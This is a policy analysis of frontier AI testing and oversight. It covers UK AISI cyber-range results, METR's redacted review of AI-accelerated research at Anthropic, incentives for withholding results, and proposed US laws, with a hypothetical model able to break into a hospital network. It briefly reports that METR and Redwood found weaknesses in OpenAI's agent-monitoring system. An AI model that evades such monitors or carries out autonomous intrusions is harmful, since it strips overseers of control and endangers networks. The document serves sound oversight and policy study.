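There is solid evidence that OpenAI's newer models are far better at attacking networks than its earlier one, but it is much less certain what would happen at an actual company with an alert security team. AISI has tested only OpenAI's models on the network so far, though it expects to test other developers' models later.

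This case is limited evidence about testing before release because both models were already public when AISI published its report. AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, but it is unclear whether that testing included Zero Energy, or whether AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra at all before launch. Nothing so far suggests that this result changed either launch. The result did help defenders. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC responded by telling organizations to reassess their resilience now.

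### What METR saw inside Anthropic

AISI could describe its test in detail because it had run the test itself. A tester who wants to know what is happening inside a company has to work from the company's own records, as METR did at Anthropic in 2026. METR is a private body, but a government tester without legal powers would also need the company's consent to see those records.

METR wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If models help build their successors, new ones may arrive faster than anyone can test them. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks on the work, from August 12 to October 29, with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff. It interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. Anthropic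 gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), most of the team concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised them. The best public evidence for this estimate is an index that combines many benchmarks, on which Anthropic's scores were rising 1.9 times as fast as before. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) stressed that the 1.9 figure is unsteady, since it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis and falls to 1.4 if models from other developers are included.

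*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that adding Anthropic's recent internal models raised the benchmark estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. Anthropic's staff were already working with these models, but someone who followed only public launches would have missed them.

METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private accounts, which differed (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research substantially, but put the speedup at less than a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also that the true figure might plausibly have passed two already. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private figures.

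The public wording was not false, but readers could not tell from it how close the figure was to two. That mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

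METR depended on Anthropic's goodwill throughout. Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance. The two had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

Anthropic also had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. This included estimates of algorithmic progress and an analysis of what might slow the research down. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the removals made METR's work harder to check.

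Anthropic's reason is believable, since a rival could learn a lot from a list of which techniques had worked. Publishing the list could also help every developer move faster, which many people concerned about AI want to avoid for safety reasons. But the same right would let a company remove something merely embarrassing, and readers have no independent way to tell why something was removed.

METR had negotiated the right to disclose that Anthropic had removed material and to explain whether its conclusions depended on that material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know roughly what is missing, but they still have to trust METR, which admitted that it could lose future access if it criticized a company's redactions. One member of its team had also discussed a role at Anthropic and declined a job offer. METR disclosed this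 and had a colleague review that person's work.

An evaluator in this position can still be blunt. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it judged that the evidence did not adequately support the company's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. It found problems with a staff survey, including a missing answer that Anthropic had counted as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because other evidence, including its own tests, supported it.

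### Why companies can afford to stay silent

According to a well-known argument, none of this should require legal powers, because honest companies will reveal what they know and everyone will suspect the companies that don't. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out a version of it in 1981.

Suppose every developer knows its model's risk score, which is equally likely to be anything from 0 (safest) to 100 (riskiest), and can publish the true score for free. If nobody published, customers would assume an average score of 50, so every developer below 50 would gain by publishing. The developers still silent would then average 75, so those between 50 and 75 would gain by publishing too. This continues until only the developer with the worst score has nothing to gain, and customers can infer its score from its silence.

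The argument fails if publishing also hurts the developer. Suppose it hurts as much as 10 extra points of risk would, because the details help rivals. Developers with scores above 80 now stay silent. Customers assume that a silent developer scores about 90, and a developer at 80 would do no better by publishing, because the 10 points of harm would be added to its score. If the harm is 30 points, every developer above 40 stays silent, and customers assume that a silent developer scores only 70. The worst developer then looks better because customers can't distinguish it from the safer developers that also stay silent.

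Silence is also safer for a developer when outsiders don't know whether it has a test result. Suppose that publishing is free again, but half of the developers never ran the test and customers can't tell which half. A developer with a bad score can now pass for one that has no score. In this example, the 41% of developers that ran the test and scored above about 59 all keep quiet.

Frontier developers can withhold test results without seeming to hide bad news, both because disclosure has a commercial cost and because the public often does not know that a result exists. METR's notice told readers that evidence was missing, so Anthropic could not pretend there was none, but the commercial cost still gave it an innocent explanation for not disclosing it. With CAISI's unpublished tests, the public often does not know there is anything to disclose. Investors may also welcome a high capability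 score that alarms a regulator, so a developer has to guess who will read it.

### Do companies act on what testers find?

In *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published by the Belfer Center in November 2026, Stephen Casper and three colleagues tried to count how often companies respond to outside evaluations. They collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organizations had published between March 2023 and August 2026, and extracted 1,120 separate findings from them.

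Most of the findings did not call for a response from anyone in particular. The researchers kept 211 that reported a problem with an identifiable model or developer and that might count as a safety hazard under developers' own published policies. Of these, 179 met their criteria for significant risk. They then looked for a public statement from the developer that it had acted on the specific finding, such as by changing the model, adding a safeguard or restricting access.

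They found no such statement for 154 of the 179 (86%). Governments and other policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 findings, but only one case led to binding action.

The 86% figure measures public accountability better than it measures neglect, because a company that fixed a flaw quietly, or without crediting the tester, would count as not having responded. OpenAI's "many changes" to GPT-5.6 would not count as a response either, because the company never described them. The figure also leaves out anything government testers told companies privately. Companies may handle those warnings better, because they can act on them before launch without embarrassment, or they may handle them worse, because nobody outside is watching.

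Even so, these findings were already public, so the companies had little to lose by explaining what they had done about them. A company that had fixed a well-known flaw would normally want the credit. A fair number of the 154 findings probably led to no specific fix, but the study cannot show how many.

Public statements do not always establish whether a problem has been fixed. Bot Mutiny described an exercise in which METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. They found several. OpenAI said it had patched those that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

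### What Americans can learn about their government's tests

In 2024, the American and British AI safety institutes published their scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, showing which tests they had used and where their results differed. The American institute, now called CAISI, no longer issues reports of this kind.

The framework under Executive Order 14409 also remains unpublished. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued for records about it under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to federal records, with exceptions that include classified information and trade secrets. On September 3, Hale (2026) covered the lawsuit in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, along with allegations that the administration could use the framework to hide corruption and manipulation of AI.

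Later that month the two sides reached an agreement. But in early November the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director wrote to the group declining to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

No public evidence shows that anyone has used the framework corruptly. The secrecy makes such an allegation hard to confirm or dismiss, which harms honest officials as well as the public.

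The government says little about its tests, so Americans hear about them mainly from the companies whose models were tested. Anthropic's account of CAISI's praise for Fable's safeguards may well be accurate. But a company can share a favorable finding and leave out an unfavorable one, and the public has no set of official reports to compare its account with.

### Is the secrecy justified?

Some of the secrecy around government testing is justified. If the government published its test questions, they would soon end up in training data, and high scores would no longer mean much. A published threshold could tempt a developer to tune its model to score just below it. Details of a successful attack might help criminals before anyone had fixed the flaw. Companies also speak more freely to testers when their competitors won't see what they said.

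These reasons for secrecy apply to test questions, attack methods and perhaps the exact threshold. They are much weaker for the names of the companies taking part, the number of models tested, the time each test took or the rules for choosing trusted partners. A hostile government would gain little from knowing that the testers had examined nine models and asked for more time on two. UK AISI works closely with Britain's cyber defense agency, yet it published its results, its costs and a long list of shortcomings in its test.

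Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find and correct. Readers of AISI's report can allow for the misconfigured router because AISI disclosed it. If a classified American test had a similar fault, only people with clearance could notice, and many of the specialists best able to spot it don't have clearance. An error could also make a dangerous model look harmless.

Developers outside the process are also at a disadvantage. In Britain's financial sandbox, later start-ups could copy arrangements they had seen the regulator accept. A small AI company that has never spoken to the NSA cannot learn from OpenAI's or Anthropic's experience in the same way. It does not know what to prepare for, much as the FDA's volunteers faced appraisals without fixed criteria. The largest developers know what to expect because they helped to design the framework.

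Secrecy gives officials more freedom too. If CAISI's informal reports to the White House led someone there to soften a finding, the public would have no earlier version to compare with the final one. The government could also withdraw a model because of a bad result, as it did with Fable, without showing that it had treated other developers the same way.

Members of Congress can ask for classified briefings, which gives them a partial check. But they would hear the results from the agencies whose work they were judging, and could not ask an outside expert what the briefing had left out.

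## Which proposed reforms would fix the faults of earlier pilots?

The most developed proposal in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would give the government a clear power to hold back a dangerous model and let the developer contest the decision. But it would not require anyone to let government scientists test a model before release, and existing laws don't either. Other proposals address narrower faults, such as secret criteria or companies' fear of what will happen to the information they share.

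### What the law already requires before release

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. By the time they release a new model, they must also publish a report that summarizes their risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. Developers set their own risk thresholds. They can publish the report on launch day, so the public may get no advance warning. Singer and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, describe this approach as trusting companies to design safety practices while giving public bodies the means to check their claims. They think California still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models.

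New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at about the same time and adds annual independent audits from 2028. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as a first among state laws. Yearly audits will not cover every model before launch, since a developer may release several between audits.

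The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, which is a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must evaluate the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules, evaluate models itself, and require developers to restrict or withdraw them. But developers can run the required evaluations themselves and do not need the Commission's approval to launch a model.

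### A legal power to hold back a model

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on July 23, 2026, with four cosponsors from both parties. It grew out of a longer draft they had negotiated for months. According to the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, Obernolte had struggled to find a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws, and Trahan said the announcement of Anthropic's Mythos had motivated her to join. Their compromise would create federal safety duties and override similar state duties.

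The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to serious harm to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of a specified kind, such as a cyberattack that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. A final order would last up to 90, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new written finding. Violations would carry fines of up to $10 million a day.

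The bill would supply the kind of legal authority that the FDA and the EPA lacked in their pilots. It would also give developers written reasons, a time limit and a route to court, which the June export controls did not provide. The Center for American Progress called the bill an early attempt at what it wants, a temporary power to restrict models, subject to court review and perhaps a congressional override. The bill requires the Secretary to notify Congress but includes no special override.

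The bill would also stop any federal official, including the president, from using any other means to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. But an official who gave a different reason could argue that this limit did not apply. Lutnick's June letter cited military-intelligence uses, so a similar letter might still be possible.

The government would also need to learn of a danger in time to use the new power. The Canary Institute's *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026), a mostly favorable review, notes that the bill requires only outside verifiers to warn the Secretary, and that only about five companies would have to hire one. It also criticizes the bill for providing no money and no power to demand documents. The criticism about documents is a little too strong, because the Commerce official in charge could order one of the largest developers, though not a smaller frontier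 developer, to undergo an extra assessment at any time.

The law covers only models whose training took more than 10^26 operations, and officials could raise that threshold but not lower it. As training methods improve, developers will be able to build equally dangerous models with less computing power, and those models might escape the law.

States would lose the ability to fill such gaps. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws the bill is meant to displace. Companies would have one set of rules instead of several, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the framework requirements in the earlier draft closely followed the state laws. But if a court struck down the federal duties, the ban on state rules might survive, because the bill does not make the ban depend on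 those duties. Anthropic argued in June that state rules should stay unless Congress passes something at least as strict as Anthropic's own proposal, according to Quartz (2026).

On the same day, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful systems, and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order them to use it. Lieu's office said in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) that in June the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". Groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation and ControlAI support the bill. Tom's Hardware reported in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* that the bill covers companies earning at least $500 million a year from such a model,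 with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying a shutdown order.

A working off switch would limit the damage from a system that its developer still runs, but not from an open-weight model that thousands of people have already downloaded. The FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act also assign emergency powers to different departments. If both passed as written, the FRONTIER Act would make its own process the only route for emergency orders, which could block many of the orders that the Kill Switch Act is meant to authorize.

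### Amodei's outline and the charge of capture

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a law that requires testing, and he set out five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30. Under his proposal, government agencies or organizations they license would test every frontier model for risks including biological threats, cyberattacks and loss of control, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). The government could block a model's release, or even its training or internal use, but only through a defined process meant to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls".

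Under this plan, developers could not refuse testing, and the tests would cover biological risk and internal models, both of which Executive Order 14409 handles poorly. Amodei would also make developers wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would give testers more time. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) gives the proposed wait as 60 to 90 days.

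A mandatory test could also become a bottleneck, since a small testing agency might hold up a harmless model for months. A Senate bill from Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal would face the same problem. It would make testing before release compulsory and put the Energy Department in charge of it, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

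David Sacks, who advises Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself. In September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026) reported that Sacks thought the fears about AI were "becoming a panic". Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, wanted rules but was also suspicious of the companies, and argued against leaving Anthropic and OpenAI to design them.

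Anthropic would probably find Amodei's rules easier to follow than its rivals would, because it already works with embedded evaluators and waits 14 days after training a model before using that model for research into stronger ones. Compliance costs also weigh more on small companies. A hypothetical cost of $20 million would be 0.4% of revenue for a developer earning $5 billion, but 40% for one earning $50 million.

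Congress can reduce this problem by exempting smaller developers from the most expensive duties, as the FRONTIER Act does. Under the act, a developer would need an outside verifier only if it had earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. The present arrangement is also open to capture by the largest developers, which helped design the testing framework in private. If officials had to publish draft rules for comment, smaller rivals and critics could at least see them and object.

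None of these plans is close to becoming law. According to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the House sent that bill to committee the day it was introduced. If it does not pass before the new Congress meets in January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, and Senate Democrats have promised comprehensive AI legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the administration would veto such legislation and that a bipartisan override was possible but unlikely.

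### Criteria that developers can see in advance

The FDA's pilot showed that it is hard to judge companies without first deciding what to look for. The administration could fix part of this problem without Congress by publishing more about how it decides which models are covered and who gets early access.

A regulator could describe the level of concern in terms of real abilities without publishing the test questions. For example, it could set the level at "breaks into a defended company network without help in at least half of attempts" and keep the network itself secret. It could also state which version of the model testers need and how long they will take. A developer could then run a similar test months before launch. Testers would still need some unannounced methods to catch a developer that tuned its model to score lower.

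The Federation of American Scientists proposed two changes to Executive Order 14409 in October 2026. The first would bring in outside assessors from research centers that the government funds but does not run, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. They would provide a technical check on the NSA's judgments, but agencies with security clearance would still make the final decision.

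These centers take no money from the developers they would assess, and they already have secure buildings and suitable staff. The federation accepts that another layer of review would add time and cost but considers the cost manageable. Independence from the NSA is a harder problem, because the centers would be checking the NSA's work while being sponsored by the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of.

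The federation also proposes that NIST publish criteria for "trusted partners", based on the functions an organization performs. A power grid operator might qualify because an attack on it would harm millions of people. Published criteria would make favoritism easier to spot. The Center for American Progress pointed out that officials could now secretly give one party's national committee a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other.

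Criteria can go out of date quickly. The FRONTIER Act would give officials 180 days to write minimum requirements for companies' safety frameworks. In that time, the length of cyber tasks that leading models can complete would grow about 2.4-fold at the rate UK AISI estimated in February 2026. Officials would do better to put the procedure in a formal rule and let technical staff update the tests more often.

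OpenAI published its own framework in June, which would make CAISI the government's main institution for evaluating frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that the framework's duties form a sequence "with unstated prerequisites", although they are presented as a list. Most of these plans have the same problem, because auditors cannot compare two developers fairly until someone has decided what both should measure.

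### Protecting what companies share

Companies in Project XL withheld information from agencies that might penalize them, and AI developers have similar reasons for caution. The FRONTIER Act would protect some of what developers share. It would exempt verifiers' reports and supporting material from freedom-of-information requests once the Commerce Department received them, and would allow only officials who need incident reports to see them.

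This would keep secrets from competitors, but a developer may fear the Commerce Department more, because it would both receive the reports and decide whether to restrict the model. The bill would not guarantee that a company can avoid a fine for a problem by reporting it promptly.

The Canary Institute notes that American aviation workers who promptly report a near miss almost always avoid discipline. A separate board with the power to demand evidence investigates crashes. A similar rule for AI could bar officials from fining a developer for a problem it promptly reported, unless the developer had lied or ignored earlier warnings. Officials would still need the power to stop a dangerous launch. Since a delay may cost the developer far more than a fine, protection from fines would only partly remove its reason to stay silent.

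If the government exempts all test results from disclosure, the public cannot tell whether officials ignored a warning. A narrower exemption could protect technical details but still require officials to publish the date, the type of problem and what they did about it.

Employees are another source of information when a company stays quiet. The bill would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially, but unlike the earlier draft, it would not protect employees from being fired for doing so. SB 53 does protect whistleblowers in California.

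### What could volunteers get in return?

The US government cannot reward AI developers with faster approval, so reformers have to look for something else.

Senator Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would offer two-year waivers of federal rules. According to Biometric Update's *US lawmaker advances new AI regulation bill amid battles over oversight*, companies could apply if they submitted plans to reduce harm to health, safety and consumers. A waiver might appeal to a company that uses AI in medicine or banking, where federal rules are extensive. The Act would do little to encourage testing of frontier models, because no federal rule stops their developers from releasing them.

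A safe harbor, which protects a company from some lawsuits if it meets set conditions, could be more valuable, but it could also weaken safety. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion in damage that its developer would have to pay for, an expected cost of $100 million. A $30 million safeguard that halved the risk would be worth buying, because it would save the developer $50 million on average. If taking part in testing protected the developer from all such claims, the safeguard would save the developer nothing.

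Congress could avoid this by protecting only developers that fix what the testers find. The FRONTIER Act offers developers no such protection, but it protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophic harm. The exception is willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury.

Rewarding developers that take part with faster government purchasing would leave victims' right to sue intact. But it would matter little to a developer that sells mainly to consumers, and it would give officials more leverage over companies. The Pentagon has already used such leverage against Anthropic. Developers might value predictability more than faster purchasing. The government could promise not to restrict a model that had passed the published tests unless new evidence emerged, much as Britain's financial regulator can promise not to take action against a firm that keeps to the terms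 of its trial.

### Auditors and evaluators inside the company

On September 29, 2026, Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. A company should monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have independent board members oversee the whole process. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no legal duty.

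The FRONTIER Act would make two kinds of outside review compulsory, including a yearly audit of whether large developers follow their own safety frameworks. This audit resembles certification in the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, which had no discernible effect on emissions. However, the bill would require the frameworks to meet federal minimum requirements.

The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed verifier to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This standard is vague and could cause the kind of trouble that "superior environmental performance" caused in Project XL. For example, a developer might predict that its model will help cure several diseases, but there is no agreed way to weigh that benefit against a small chance of a disastrous cyberattack.

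Some of the bill's other rules are stronger. A verifier would have access to staff and unredacted records, and would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The report would have to describe any limits on access. If the developer removed too much from the public version, officials could ask the Commerce Department to review the redactions. METR had no such backing when Anthropic removed evidence from its report.

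The developer would still choose and pay its verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to be lenient. However, the government would have to revoke a verifier's license if the verifier approved a model that turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had warned of the problem and recommended a fix. That rule might make verifiers too cautious, but it gives them a strong reason to report problems.

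These reviews would also be slow to start. If Congress passed the bill on March 1, 2027, and officials took the full 180 days to write licensing rules and licensed a verifier the day they finished, the largest developers would not need a verifier until late August 2028.

Companies can give evaluators access much earlier. Amodei wants the law to require embedded evaluators with "roughly employee-like access", and Anthropic has begun working with some voluntarily. Embedded evaluators could notice a problem while a model is still in training, when it is cheaper to fix. A legal right of access would also let them criticize the company without fear of losing that access. But evaluators who work beside a company's staff for months may come to share its outlook or hope for a job there, so they would need limits on how long they stay and where they work next.

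### A serious finding three weeks before launch

Suppose one of the largest developers plans to release a model called Heron on May 22. On May 1, its staff find that Heron, with its safeguards off, can break into a realistic hospital network without human help.

Under the present arrangement, when a company gets a worrying test result, nobody outside the company knows, and no federal law requires it to tell anyone. California's law requires the company to publish a summary of its risk assessments by the launch date, but a worrying test result is not in itself an incident that it must report.

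A prudent developer would probably contact the Commerce Department's testing center and might ask the NSA whether Heron is a covered model. The NSA would compare Heron with a classified threshold, which the developer may never have seen. The launch is three weeks away, so the developer would have to postpone it to give the government the full 30 days of access, and postpone it further to add time for trusted partners.

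The developer formally decides what to do next. Worried officials could ask it to delay, as they did with GPT-5.6, or try export controls again. They face no deadline and do not have to publish their reasons. The developer could negotiate or sue, but it might lose months of sales before a court ruled. If the developer tells nobody and its safeguards fail in June, hospitals will have had no time to prepare.

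Now suppose that the FRONTIER Act is law and that the Secretary of Commerce has published methods for judging cyber risk. The bill mentions such methods but does not require them. The developer applies them and finds that Heron exceeds the level of concern. The developer's verifier, which has continuing access to the developer's records, concludes on May 5 that the risk is both catastrophic and imminent.

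| Date | What happens | What the bill requires |
|---|---|---|
| May 8 | The verifier alerts the Secretary | An alert within 72 hours |
| May 9 | The Secretary notifies the developer, which proposes a fix | A chance to respond, unless the danger is too urgent |
| May 15 | The Secretary blocks public release but lets hospitals' security teams use Heron | An expiry date within 45 days |
| May 18 | Congress receives the order and the developer requests a hearing | Notice to Congress within 3 days; a request within 10 |
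| June 17 | The Secretary rules against the developer | A decision within 30 days of the request |
| June 18 | The Secretary issues and publishes a final order | A written finding and an expiry date within 90 days |
| June 19 | The developer sues | A court schedule within 10 days |

The developer now knows why the government acted and what would end the restriction. At the hearing, the Secretary must disclose the evidence and show that it justifies the order. But the hearing officer may work for the Secretary, and no court can review the order until it becomes final, except on constitutional claims. The first independent review therefore begins four weeks after the planned launch.

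Fixing the problem may be quicker. If the developer builds a better safeguard by May 29 and applies to have the order lifted, the Secretary must answer by June 12, and must lift the order if the developer has met the order's stated conditions. The public would then see the decision, with redactions. If the first order expired instead, the bill would not require the Secretary to publish it.

The outcome could be quite different if the verifier considered the danger serious but not imminent. The verifier would have until May 12 to report that the existing safeguards were no longer adequate. The developer would then have a week to respond, and the verifier would have another week, until May 26, to judge the response. But the developer could legally launch Heron on May 22, four days before that judgment was due.

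Amodei's plan would close this gap by requiring the test before the launch. UK AISI's automated tests take one to two weeks, so they could fit into the time left for Heron. Its most thorough tests might not fit, in which case someone would have to decide whether to delay the launch until the results arrived.
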